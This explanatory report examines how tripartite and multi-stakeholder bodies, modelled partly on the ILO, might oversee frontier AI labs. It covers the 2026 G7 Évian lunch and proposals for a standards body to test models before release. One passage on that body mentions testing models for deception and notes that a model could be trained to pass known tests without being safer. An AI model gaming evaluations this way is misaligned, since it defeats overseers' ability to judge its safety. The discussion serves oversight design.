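# Tripartite and Multi-Stakeholder Bodies for Overseeing Frontier AI

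## What is a tripartite or multi-stakeholder oversight body?

An oversight body is an organisation that sets standards for the developers of a technology, checks their conduct, or advises those who do. Many such bodies belong to a single government, but a tripartite body gives seats and votes to three fixed groups. The oldest working example is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency where governments, employers and workers have voted together since 1919. A multi-stakeholder body seats several kinds of affected party, with or without votes, and sometimes includes no government. Both kinds of body now have advocates for overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under either, the companies that build these models (frontier labs) would sit alongside governments and civil society, meaning organisations outside government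 and business, such as unions, charities, campaign groups and consumer groups.

Two of those three parties met on 17 June 2026 in Évian-les-Bains, France, when the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, held a working lunch on AI with executives from twelve technology companies. The official record, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), gives its length as about 110 minutes and lists the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) adds guest governments and the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. Neither list includes a union, a consumer group or any other civil-society organisation. Unions had been consulted separately in April, when their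 representatives and other official "engagement groups" met the French foreign minister, according to TUAC's *Trade unions challenge G7 to confront structural inequality behind global imbalances* (2026). Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described the scene at Évian as a table for heads of state and technology executives "with the rest of the world looking on".

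Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks, according to WGAU Radio's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He said that society as a whole should shape the technology, but described the forum as a venue for cooperation "among nations". Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that his colleague Chris Lehane told reporters the United States would lead the process and that agreed standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models.

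The lunch did not produce an oversight body. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counted 172 commitments in the summit's nine documents, few of them on AI itself. The format was not wholly new either. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) traces it to a session with internet executives at the 2011 Deauville summit. Évian is a clear example of an arrangement without a third party, which raises the question of what one would have added.

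### Frontier AI and the work of oversight

A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary later, so someone has to keep updating the definition of a frontier model. In the United States, the executive branch does this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Few companies are close to the frontier, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this an advantage because the state can keep track of them without a huge increase in its capacity.

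Overseeing those firms involves several jobs. Someone must set standards for what a lab has to do before it releases a model and how much risk is too much. Someone must test the models, for instance for their ability to break into computer systems. Inspectors have to examine the lab's security, its records, and its in-house use of unreleased models. After an accident or a near miss, investigators need to find out what happened. And a lab that breaks the rules should face a penalty, from a fine to an order to withdraw the model.

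Governments already do parts of this. The US order gives federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release, if the developer agrees, and it expressly does not create a licensing regime. The US government can also stop a model's deployment through export controls, which were made for other purposes. In June it used them to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline to comply. Before that, in April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) had held that no institution could compel a frontier lab to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment.

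The jobs require different people. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, on which a nurse or a union official has as much standing as an engineer. Testing takes technical skill and access to secrets, and imposing penalties takes legal authority. A body could sensibly divide seats among stakeholder groups for one job but not for another.

### Who decides

In an intergovernmental body, states make the decisions. Companies and campaigners may attend, speak and sit on committees, but they have no vote. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, is one example. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, point out that many kinds of organisation contribute to the ITU's work, but only member states vote on its treaty regulations and constitution. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT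 for AI*, proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate.

A tripartite body gives three fixed groups both seats and votes, as the ILO does. "Tripartism" has a different meaning in the theory of regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) uses it for an arrangement between a regulator, the firm it regulates and a public interest group. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Nobody votes in this arrangement, and the group's power comes from its information and its right to go to court.

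Multi-stakeholder bodies are harder to define than tripartite ones. Raymond and DeNardis require at least two classes of actor, a shared task of public concern, and procedural rules that spread authority among the participants. The four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. These combine in eleven ways (six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together), and the rules can spread authority equally or unequally, which makes 22 possible forms. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about who is in charge. Raymond and DeNardis thought many functions of internet governance were closer to industry self-regulation, although its practitioners routinely describe it as multi-stakeholder. The best-known example in AI is the Partnership on AI, which six technology companies and laboratories, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, founded in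 2016. *Regulating Reality* (2025) describes a board that balances industry with public-benefit organisations and a membership drawn mostly from civil society, but also records complaints that the organisation is too close to industry.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. Such a body can become a full voting member of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global association of market regulators, if it is the primary securities regulator in its jurisdiction. Enforcement distinguishes a self-regulatory organisation from a set of voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* examined the frontier labs' voluntary commitments, including those made at the White House in July 2023, and found that the only accountability mechanism was the labs' own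 reporting.

### Four design choices

Any of these bodies has to settle who sits on it, who chooses those people, how it counts votes, and what powers it has.

Setting up an oversight body involves deciding whether each member will advise or vote, as well as who the members will be. Advisory members can read the papers, speak and object, while voting members can also change the result. The UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, has an advisory board with members from business, civil society, labour and the UN. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes giving stakeholders more power where the risk is higher, from public comment and hearings on low-risk uses of AI to binding decisions on high-risk uses, which stakeholder groups could veto. Advisory members can still be useful, because one who sees a worrying test result can argue against releasing the model and, if the rules allow, tell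 the public.

Choosing the members is probably the most contested of the four. In the simplest version of the scheme in *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), either the state or an umbrella council of public interest groups picks the group that will take part. A state can pick a friendly group, which creates a government-controlled seat. This is a seat intended for another party whose holder a government chooses or directs. An umbrella council may keep newcomers out. The paper also relays two suggestions for letting citizens choose. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would admit and on what terms. Or every citizen could receive a voucher that directs public money to a group, and the state would seat the groups that collected the most. The ILO requires governments to choose employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative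 organisations on each side.

The voting rule determines how much power a group gains by controlling another group's seat. Suppose a body has twelve members, with six from governments, three from frontier labs and three from civil society, and the government members vote together. Under pooled voting, which counts all seats together, a decision needs seven votes, so the governments need to control only one more seat. Under chamber voting, each group must approve the decision separately, so one more seat would not be enough, and the governments would need two of the three votes in each of the other groups. However, chamber voting risks deadlock, because two lab members could block any decision. Some bodies instead adjust how much each group's vote counts. The Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials, which writes standards for products such as biofuels, has seven chambers of equal weight: three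 for companies, three for civil society, and one that governments share with intergovernmental organisations and academics.

Even a unanimous vote has little effect if ignoring it has no consequences. The Global Compact's principles, for example, are not binding. By contrast, the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering, and countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in the financial markets. Tom Wheeler cites this example in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Some bodies prefer to have less power. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI made no policy recommendations in its first report, presented in July 2026, because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

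### The case for shared seats

Each party has something the others lack. The labs train the models, see them before anyone else and know most about their faults. Kirton wrote on the eve of the Évian lunch that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked them all. Governments have the legal authority to turn a standard into law, fine a company or forbid a release. The public bears much of the risk, including lost jobs, discrimination by automated systems and attacks on hospital computers.

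Governments have interests of their own in AI, including elected governments that might say they already speak for the public. Altman seemed to assume that they do when he said at Évian that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", as Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reported. But governments want their national companies to win, and they are also customers, who may object to restrictions that an oversight body might want to encourage. In a June 2026 memorandum, for example, the US president ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Governments' priorities also differ from those of other groups. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only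 group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, but the split suggests that a body of governments alone would start with a different agenda from one that included other groups.

Ayres and Braithwaite offer a further argument that applies uncomfortably well to frontier AI. They model regulation as a repeated game in which a firm can comply or evade and a regulator can cooperate or punish. In any single round, the firm does better by evading and the regulator by punishing, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When they expect to keep dealing with each other, both have a reason to show restraint, and cooperation can develop. But the same familiarity also encourages capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.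 A study of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies, in a single industry, through the same inspectors, many of whom had worked in that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an outsider cannot easily tell healthy cooperation from capture, since these findings are equally consistent with both.

Frontier AI is a single industry with few companies and a small pool of specialists. The US government's testing centre has evaluation agreements with just five developers. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep such relationships, because cooperation is useful, but would include a public interest group in the discussions. The group would have the right to see what the regulator sees and to go to court if the regulator fails to act.

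### The objection: who answers for the decision?

When governments, labs and charities share seats on an oversight body, it can become unclear who is responsible for its decisions, and a company may value the body for that reason. Suppose the body approves a model, and a criminal later uses it to shut down a power grid. The government says that it followed expert advice, the lab points to the approval, and the charities say that the others outvoted them, though their names are on the decision. Voters can remove a minister, but they have no way to remove a committee of this kind.

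*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for a clear division of responsibilities, in which governments set the rules and answer for them while businesses manage risk directly. Wheeler, who wants civil society involved, has a similar concern about accountability. The Brookings article warns that a standards process confined to technical questions would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". Wheeler proposes that industry and civil society help write enforceable standards for how companies behave, with governments overseeing the whole process. This partly addresses the concern, because many parties contribute and one remains answerable. However, industry and civil society would have less power than on a body where they could vote, since the government could overrule them.

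Ayres and Braithwaite concede that industry can capture the added party, a public interest group, as well as the regulator, and that appointing a guardian for each guardian would never end. They rely instead on competition between groups, so that one that grows too comfortable should fear that a rival will expose and replace it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to their book, objects that they underrate the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. The objection has force where expertise is scarce, because a group has little reason to fear replacement if no rival understands the subject.

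Companies also join such bodies voluntarily and can leave when a project no longer suits them, as CIVICUS's *Multistakeholderism* stresses. A law could prevent this by requiring labs to submit to the body, but only a government can pass one. Even a body with equal votes would therefore depend on one member, the government, for its power over the labs.

One can accept the need for several overseers and still doubt that they should share one body. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no organisation controls the whole chain from computing power to finished application, and recommends several partly independent centres that watch one another. Courts, regulators, insurers and newspapers could do this as separate institutions, each answering for its own decisions. Research has not established which design works better. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global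 Governance Gap* (2023), a review of two decades of writing on multi-stakeholder bodies, found too few studies that compare cases across different fields and too little work on accountability and legitimacy. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and called for practical trials to find out where it holds.

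## How does the International Labour Organization's three-party system work?

The ILO began as Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace treaty with Germany, and now has 187 member states. Its main organ, the International Labour Conference, meets every year to adopt labour standards. The Governing Body, a smaller executive, sets the Conference's agenda and steers the organisation between sessions. A permanent secretariat, the International Labour Office, does the research and drafting. Employers and workers vote alongside governments in both the Conference and the Governing Body. In *The ILO’s Role in Global Governance*, Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker call this structure revolutionary for its time and note that the same three parties still operate by essentially the same rules.

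### Why employers and workers got votes

During the First World War, union conferences demanded that the peace settlement include protection for workers, whose labour had kept the war effort going. By 1919 governments had their own reasons to listen. Soldiers were coming home to unemployment or bad jobs, and the founders wrote in the preamble to the ILO's constitution that injustice at work produced unrest great enough to endanger world peace. They also saw that a country that shortened its working day could lose trade to one that did not, so each had a reason to wait for the others.

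An ordinary treaty might have dealt with the competition. Several governments had signed one in 1906 against using white phosphorus, a poison, to make matches. But a treaty would probably have done less about the unrest, because governments negotiating alone would have left out both sides of the conflict. Votes gave union leaders a reason to pursue their demands through an institution and let employers oppose rules they thought unworkable. Governments kept half the votes, which is understandable, since only they could turn an agreed text into law.

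### Four delegates from each country

Under the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), each member state sends four delegates to the Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so those from the same country can vote against one another. The US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, an annotated edition of the Versailles text, has the same rules in almost the same words.

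The government formally nominates all four delegates. It must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations of each group, "if such organizations exist", and the Conference can refuse a delegate by a two-thirds vote if it finds the government broke this rule. Delegates may bring up to two advisers for each agenda item. Unless the delegate appoints an adviser as a deputy, the adviser cannot vote and can speak only at the delegate's request and with the Conference president's permission.

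If a government chooses to send an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer may sit and speak but not vote. This protects the balance between employers and workers, but it does not reduce the government's own weight, because the government keeps its two votes while the country's total falls from four to two. The same rule applies when the Conference refuses to admit a delegate, so rejecting a worker delegate whom the government chose improperly also takes away the vote of that country's employer delegate.

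The Conference uses pooled voting, which means it counts all the votes together. If every member state sends a full delegation and everyone votes, governments have 374 votes and employers and workers have 187 each, for a total of 748. A convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 499. Governments cannot reach that number alone, and neither can employers and workers together. Governments and one of the other groups can, with 561. Blocking a convention takes 250 votes, so a united employers' group would need 32 governments to join it.

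No group has a veto under this system, and each needs allies in the others. The constitution makes an exception to pooled voting when a state outside the United Nations applies to join the ILO. The Conference can admit it only with the support of two-thirds of all delegates, including two-thirds of the government delegates who vote.

### The Governing Body

The Governing Body has 56 full members in the same 2:1:1 ratio, with 28 for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. Another 66 deputy members attend without a vote. The Governing Body appoints the Director-General, who runs the secretariat. It also prepares the budget and can order an inquiry into a government's conduct. In *Who Decides?*, Louis (2019) found that members see the Governing Body as the place where "everything is at stake".

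Ten of the 28 government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". WFUNA (2025), a federation of associations that support the UN, lists them as Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The original Governing Body of 24 had eight such seats. In 1922 the League of Nations determined which states qualified for them using an index that included the length of a country's railway track, the horsepower used in its industry and the size of its merchant fleet.

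Since then, states' industrial importance has changed faster than the allocation of seats. According to Louis, the list last changed in 1983, and African governments in particular still want the reserved seats abolished or shared with Africa. A constitutional amendment adopted in 1986 would abolish them, but it has never come into force. Amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including five of the ten that hold the reserved seats. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that in spring 2026 the Governing Body agreed to reassess which states qualify and put the decision on its agenda for November.

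Employers' and workers' delegates at the Conference elect their own groups' members of the Governing Body, who sit as individuals and do not represent their countries. In 2024 the three groups voted by secret ballot in separate electoral colleges, according to African Shapers' *African women elected to ILO Governing Body*. Louis found that these elections are mostly a formality because the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), a global union federation, settles the workers' names in advance, and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) does the same for employers. Regional groups of states choose most of the government members. The same person can hold posts in both a nominating organisation and the Governing Body. African Shapers reports that Jacqueline Mugo, a Kenyan lawyer, became president of the IOE in the same month that the employers elected her to the Governing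 Body.

Because of the federations' influence, a delegate's standing does not depend entirely on their country's power. For example, Roy Trotman, a union leader from Barbados, chaired the workers' group from 2002 to 2011. China and Russia, by contrast, have reserved government seats but had great difficulty entering the employers' and workers' groups. No Russian employer joined the Governing Body until the late 1990s, and no Chinese employer or worker did until about 2000. All of them joined as deputies.

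Employer and worker representatives also stay longer. Most serve at least two three-year terms, and one Mexican union leader served from 1954 to 1999. Government representatives change more often, and many delegates told Louis that this turnover and the division into regional blocs weaken governments in negotiations. The main exception is an informal group of about thirty rich market economies, which includes the largest contributors to the budget and meets almost daily during the Conference. Louis concludes that this group holds most of the governments' decision-making power. Because the Governing Body now settles most questions by consensus, coordination can matter as much as the number of seats.

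### The secretariat as a fourth party

Delegates whom Louis interviewed often described the ILO as "quadripartite", counting the secretariat as a fourth party. Secretariat staff have no vote, and the constitution forbids them to take instructions from any government or other outside authority. They have influence because they work there all year, writing background reports, drafting texts and advising governments on new laws, while many delegates attend for only two weeks. In 1973, the political scientist Robert Cox called the organisation a "limited monarchy", with the Director-General as a monarch whose power is constrained.

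The secretariat has also been a main source of change. Jakovleski and colleagues argue that governments, unions and employers all have an interest in preserving an arrangement that favours them, so new ideas tend to come from the Director-General or from outside. In the 1990s, for example, Director-General Michel Hansenne pressed for greater use of recommendations, which are non-binding guidelines. The change required no amendment to the constitution, and the three parties could accept it without giving anything up.

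### Should other civil-society groups have votes?

The ILO gives votes to one part of civil society, the unions. Other groups have wanted a role since the beginning, when cooperatives complained that the new organisation would decide matters affecting them without their participation. Under Juan Somavía, Director-General from 1999 to 2012, the idea of admitting more groups became known as "tripartism plus". Unions and employers have generally opposed it together, and governments are divided.

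International non-governmental organisations can obtain observer status, which gives them access to documents and a chance to be consulted. A sympathetic government, union or employers' federation can also bring these organisations' experts to the Conference as advisers. In 2011, when the Conference adopted a convention on domestic work, about a dozen delegations included representatives of domestic workers' associations. Louis found that outside groups had considerable influence on that convention and on an earlier one against the worst forms of child labour, but depended on members to take up their proposals. Members also limited the groups' speaking time and rebuked some for applauding or booing amendments.

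Unions and employers object mainly that these groups are not representative. A union can say how many members it has and how they elected its leaders, whereas a campaign group may answer only to its donors. They also worry about collective bargaining, because if a charity can speak for workers in Geneva, a government or company might negotiate with charities instead of unions at home too. Unions also fear that giving seats to organisations built around informal work, such as street vending or unregistered domestic service, could make that work permanent, when unions want to turn it into regular employment.

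These are serious reasons, but they come from parties who would lose influence if the membership grew. The argument about representation can also count against unions in occupations where few people belong to one. Jakovleski and colleagues note that critics have long questioned whether the ILO's own parties are representative enough. Asking any new group to show whom it represents and how it chose its leaders would be fairer than excluding every group that is not a union or an employers' body. The ILO is currently a precedent for giving votes to unions and employers, but not to civil society in general.

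### How a convention comes about

The Governing Body decides which subjects come before the Conference, after considering suggestions from governments, representative employers' and workers' organisations, and other international bodies. A government may object to an item, but the Conference can keep the item by a two-thirds vote.

The secretariat then studies member states' law and practice and sends out a report with a questionnaire. Governments consult their national employers' and workers' organisations before replying. The secretariat uses the answers to prepare proposed conclusions, which a committee of the Conference debates at the first of two annual sessions. The secretariat then turns the results into a draft, collects another round of comments, and brings a revised text to the second session, where delegates amend it line by line. Joyce (2026), in *Report on the International Labour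 Conference 2026*, credits this "double discussion" to Alfred O'Rahilly, an Irish government delegate who proposed it in 1925. O'Rahilly wanted the first reading to settle principles and the second the specific provisions.

The final text needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. It can be a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or a non-binding recommendation. The Conference often adopts one of each, with the recommendation explaining how to apply the convention.

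Unusually for a treaty, every member state must then put the new convention before its competent authority, normally its parliament, within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. This applies even to governments that voted against it. Parliament can refuse, but the government must still report to the ILO, when the Governing Body asks, on the state of its law and practice and on what is preventing ratification. If parliament agrees, the government registers its ratification and must put the convention into effect at home. It cannot ratify with reservations, although some conventions contain clauses that allow exceptions.

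### Supervision and complaints

A state that ratifies a convention must report periodically on how it is applying the convention and give copies of its reports to the country's employers' and workers' organisations, which can add comments. *The International Labor Organisation System*, a guide from the human rights federation FIDH, describes the two committees that then examine the reports. A committee of independent experts publishes its observations early each year. A committee of the Conference, made up of governments, employers and workers, then discusses selected cases in public. Both committees date from a 1926 decision.

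At the June 2026 session, the Conference committee examined 23 countries and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar. Speaking there can be risky. Joyce, who attended for the Irish unions, reports that the headquarters of a Panamanian union confederation was raided while its leaders were in Geneva for the discussion of Panama, and that the workers' group called the raid a reprisal. The groups can also disagree over how the committees interpret a convention, most seriously in a long dispute over the right to strike.

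Any union or employers' association can also start a case by sending the ILO a "representation" that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. If the government gives no satisfactory answer, the Governing Body can publish the representation. A complaint is more serious. A Conference delegate or another state that has ratified the same convention can file one, or the Governing Body can begin the procedure itself. The Governing Body may then appoint a commission of inquiry, which establishes the facts and recommends what the government should do and by when. The government has three months to accept the recommendations or say whether it will take the case to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is final. If the government still fails to comply, the Governing Body can recommend "such action as it may deem wise and expedient" to the Conference.

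Complaints have had varied results. A complaint against Qatar over forced labour ended after three years when the government agreed to a technical cooperation programme with the ILO. Bangladesh, which also faced a complaint, amended its labour law after talks with employers and unions, and in spring 2026 the Governing Body put off any further action until at least March 2027. In June 2025 the Governing Body appointed a three-member commission of inquiry on Nicaragua. Even the final stage can achieve little against a determined government. The Conference adopted measures against Belarus in 2023, but in November 2025 the Governing Body noted that Belarus had once again sent no new information on carrying out the recommendations.

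The ILO has no inspectors who can enter a workplace on their own authority, and it cannot fine anyone. It relies on publicity, technical help and the willingness of other states to act. The system gives employers and workers the power to force a government to answer in public, which they would not have if only states could complain.

### Convention No. 193 on platform work

The ILO's newest convention covers companies that use software to manage people, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for this work. The convention shows how the three groups bargain over a fast-changing technology.

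The process took four years, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* by Sangam Tripathy, who advises an Indian federation of app-based drivers and couriers. It began in 2022 with a meeting of experts from the three groups, which ended without conclusions. In 2023 the Governing Body placed the subject on the Conference's agenda despite strong opposition from employers. The secretariat issued four reports between January 2024 and March 2026. The first discussion, in June 2025, settled only about 15 per cent of the proposed text, leaving the rest for the second.

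Delegates finished the convention on the night of 11 June 2026 and adopted it the next day, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. They ran out of time for the accompanying recommendation, which Tripathy expects to return in two or three years. The governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted in favour, those of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain's abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*. The US representative opposed a prescriptive, binding convention for a fast-changing part of the economy.

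Employers had fought the proposal from the start, but only eight delegates, some of them from governments, voted no. ITUC-Asia Pacific, a regional union federation, reports that most of its region's employers voted in favour. Concessions the employers had won help explain why. An early version would have had states decide whether someone is an employee "primarily" by the facts of the work. The final text uses "mainly" and adds "among other elements". Platform workers who are employees must receive at least any minimum wage that applies, but states need only consider extending this to the self-employed. Unions won a broad definition that covers all platforms and workers, online or in person. With important support from governments, they also defeated some employers' argument that platforms cannot be responsible for harassment by customers. Of Tripathy's 21 verdicts on parts of the text, eight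 are wins for workers, nine are losses and four are mixed. This tally suggests a real compromise, even though Tripathy, as a union adviser, might be expected to stress the losses.

The rules on automated management are in Articles 13 to 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). States that ratify must require platforms to do the following:

- Before people start work, tell them and their representatives about any automated system that monitors or evaluates them or generates decisions about their work, and how far it affects their conditions or their access to work.
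- On request, give a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms a worker's working arrangements or access to work.
- On request, review an automated decision that withholds money due, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the engagement.

Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in the explanations and reviews. The text does not state that a person must make the final decision, so it is weaker than the "human review" that Joyce's account lists among the convention's protections. Tripathy reports that an earlier draft required human review. That draft also required platforms not to let their systems infringe workers' basic rights, whereas the convention requires states to ensure "responsible use". These articles do not give regulators or unions the right to inspect the software, and Article 24 requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive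 information. A driver could therefore learn why an app closed an account even though no one outside the company could check how the system works.

The same article requires states to consult the most representative organisations of employers and workers when they put the convention into effect. Tripathy criticises the negotiators for dropping a reference to platform workers' own organisations, such as the International Alliance of App-based Transport Workers, from this requirement, and thinks this favours mainstream unions. Elsewhere, the convention does require states to consult such organisations, where they exist, before exempting any category of worker or platform, and it requires companies to inform them about automated systems.

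India's delegation split over the convention. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws* reports that the employer and worker delegates voted in favour while the government abstained. The government had argued that countries needed room to design rules for their own labour markets, and that an early international commitment could constrain a changing industry. It had a lot at stake, since India had about 12 million gig workers in the 2025 financial year, up from 7.7 million four years earlier, and a shortage of regular jobs. An ordinary intergovernmental body would have recorded only India's abstention, but the ILO's record also shows that the country's employers and unions supported the convention. They may be able to cite those votes when arguing for ratification, but the decision belongs to the Indian state.

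### Conventions bind states, not companies

A convention binds only the member states that ratify it. Convention No. 193 will come into force a year after the second ratification is registered. Its main provisions begin with "Each Member shall", so a platform has new duties only when a state creates them through its laws, its courts or collective agreements. The employer delegates who voted for the text did not commit any company to follow it.

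Ratification can be slow. Almost all countries have ratified the ILO's core conventions, on subjects such as forced labour and discrimination, but the 2011 convention on domestic workers had only 25 ratifications when Jakovleski and colleagues wrote about it some eight years later. The United States, which voted against Convention No. 193, has often declined to ratify ILO conventions. If a convention on frontier AI worked the same way, American labs would have no duties under it at home unless the United States ratified it.

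ILO standards have some influence by other routes. Jakovleski and colleagues examined 279 trade agreements and found that 81 of those concluded between 1993 and 2017 included labour provisions. Agreements that cite the ILO refer most often to a non-binding 1998 declaration on basic rights at work, and governments have rarely used the sanctions available to them. ILO standards can also reach foreign companies, because a state that ratifies Convention No. 193 must apply it to platforms operating in its territory, wherever they are headquartered. A similar rule for frontier AI could cover an American lab that sold its models in a ratifying country, but that country would need regulators able to enforce it.

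## How are the bodies proposed or set up for frontier AI designed?

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body that would test frontier models before their release. He had outlined the idea a month earlier at Évian, where, Brookings reported, he asked for a US-led body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Rival proposals include a federal agency, an international agency and a system of licensed private auditors. The European Union, the United Nations and the White House have each set up their own arrangements. No body now operating divides votes on frontier AI among governments, companies and civil society.

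### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms under a federal regulator. The body would write tests for deception and for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body would also decide which models count as frontier models, using scores on benchmarks that it would keep updating. Developers whose models score below the threshold, such as start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

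Testing would be voluntary at first, with labs sharing a model up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the US executive order of June. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis suggests that this requirement could apply to foreign models and to open ones, which developers publish for anyone to download. The labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would build its own and keep them from the labs, since a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

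The essay names only two kinds of board member, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. An interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives more detail. Independent members would hold a majority, and they would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Industry, government and open-source representatives would also sit on the board.

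Neither version has a seat for civil society. The open-source members come closest, but they would represent people who build AI. Hassabis writes that questions about values and the future economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he treats those as further questions for society to resolve and gives the standards body the technical ones. The two kinds of question are hard to separate. An expert can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen, but setting the pass mark for that test means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

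Hassabis also leaves open who would appoint the board and how it would vote. If all the members' votes were counted together, an independent majority could outvote the labs, the government and the open-source developers combined, so whoever appointed that majority would largely control the body. The labs might claim the right to appoint it because they pay for the body, and the government might claim it because it oversees the body. Even a neutral appointer would have trouble finding experts with no ties to the industry, since several Turing Award winners in AI have worked for Google or Meta.

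The money would come mostly from industry, because the body would need to hire scarce specialists and buy a great deal of computing power. The US Commerce Department's existing testing centre has no industry funding and a small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Industry could easily pay more, but a lab that disliked a test result could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, though only a government could impose one.

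Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Altman endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk of xAI was more guarded, calling it a good starting point for discussion. The labs had a commercial reason to want a predictable process. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

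The plan's most obvious gap is that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would persuade Chinese developers to hand over their models. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* identifies only one incentive, access to the US market, which may matter little to a company that gives its model away online.

### The labs go ahead without the government

For a few weeks federal backing looked likely. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for the idea. Two days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy) said the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator of this type.

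The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This account comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information.

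The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on the body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they had not announced a launch. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair.

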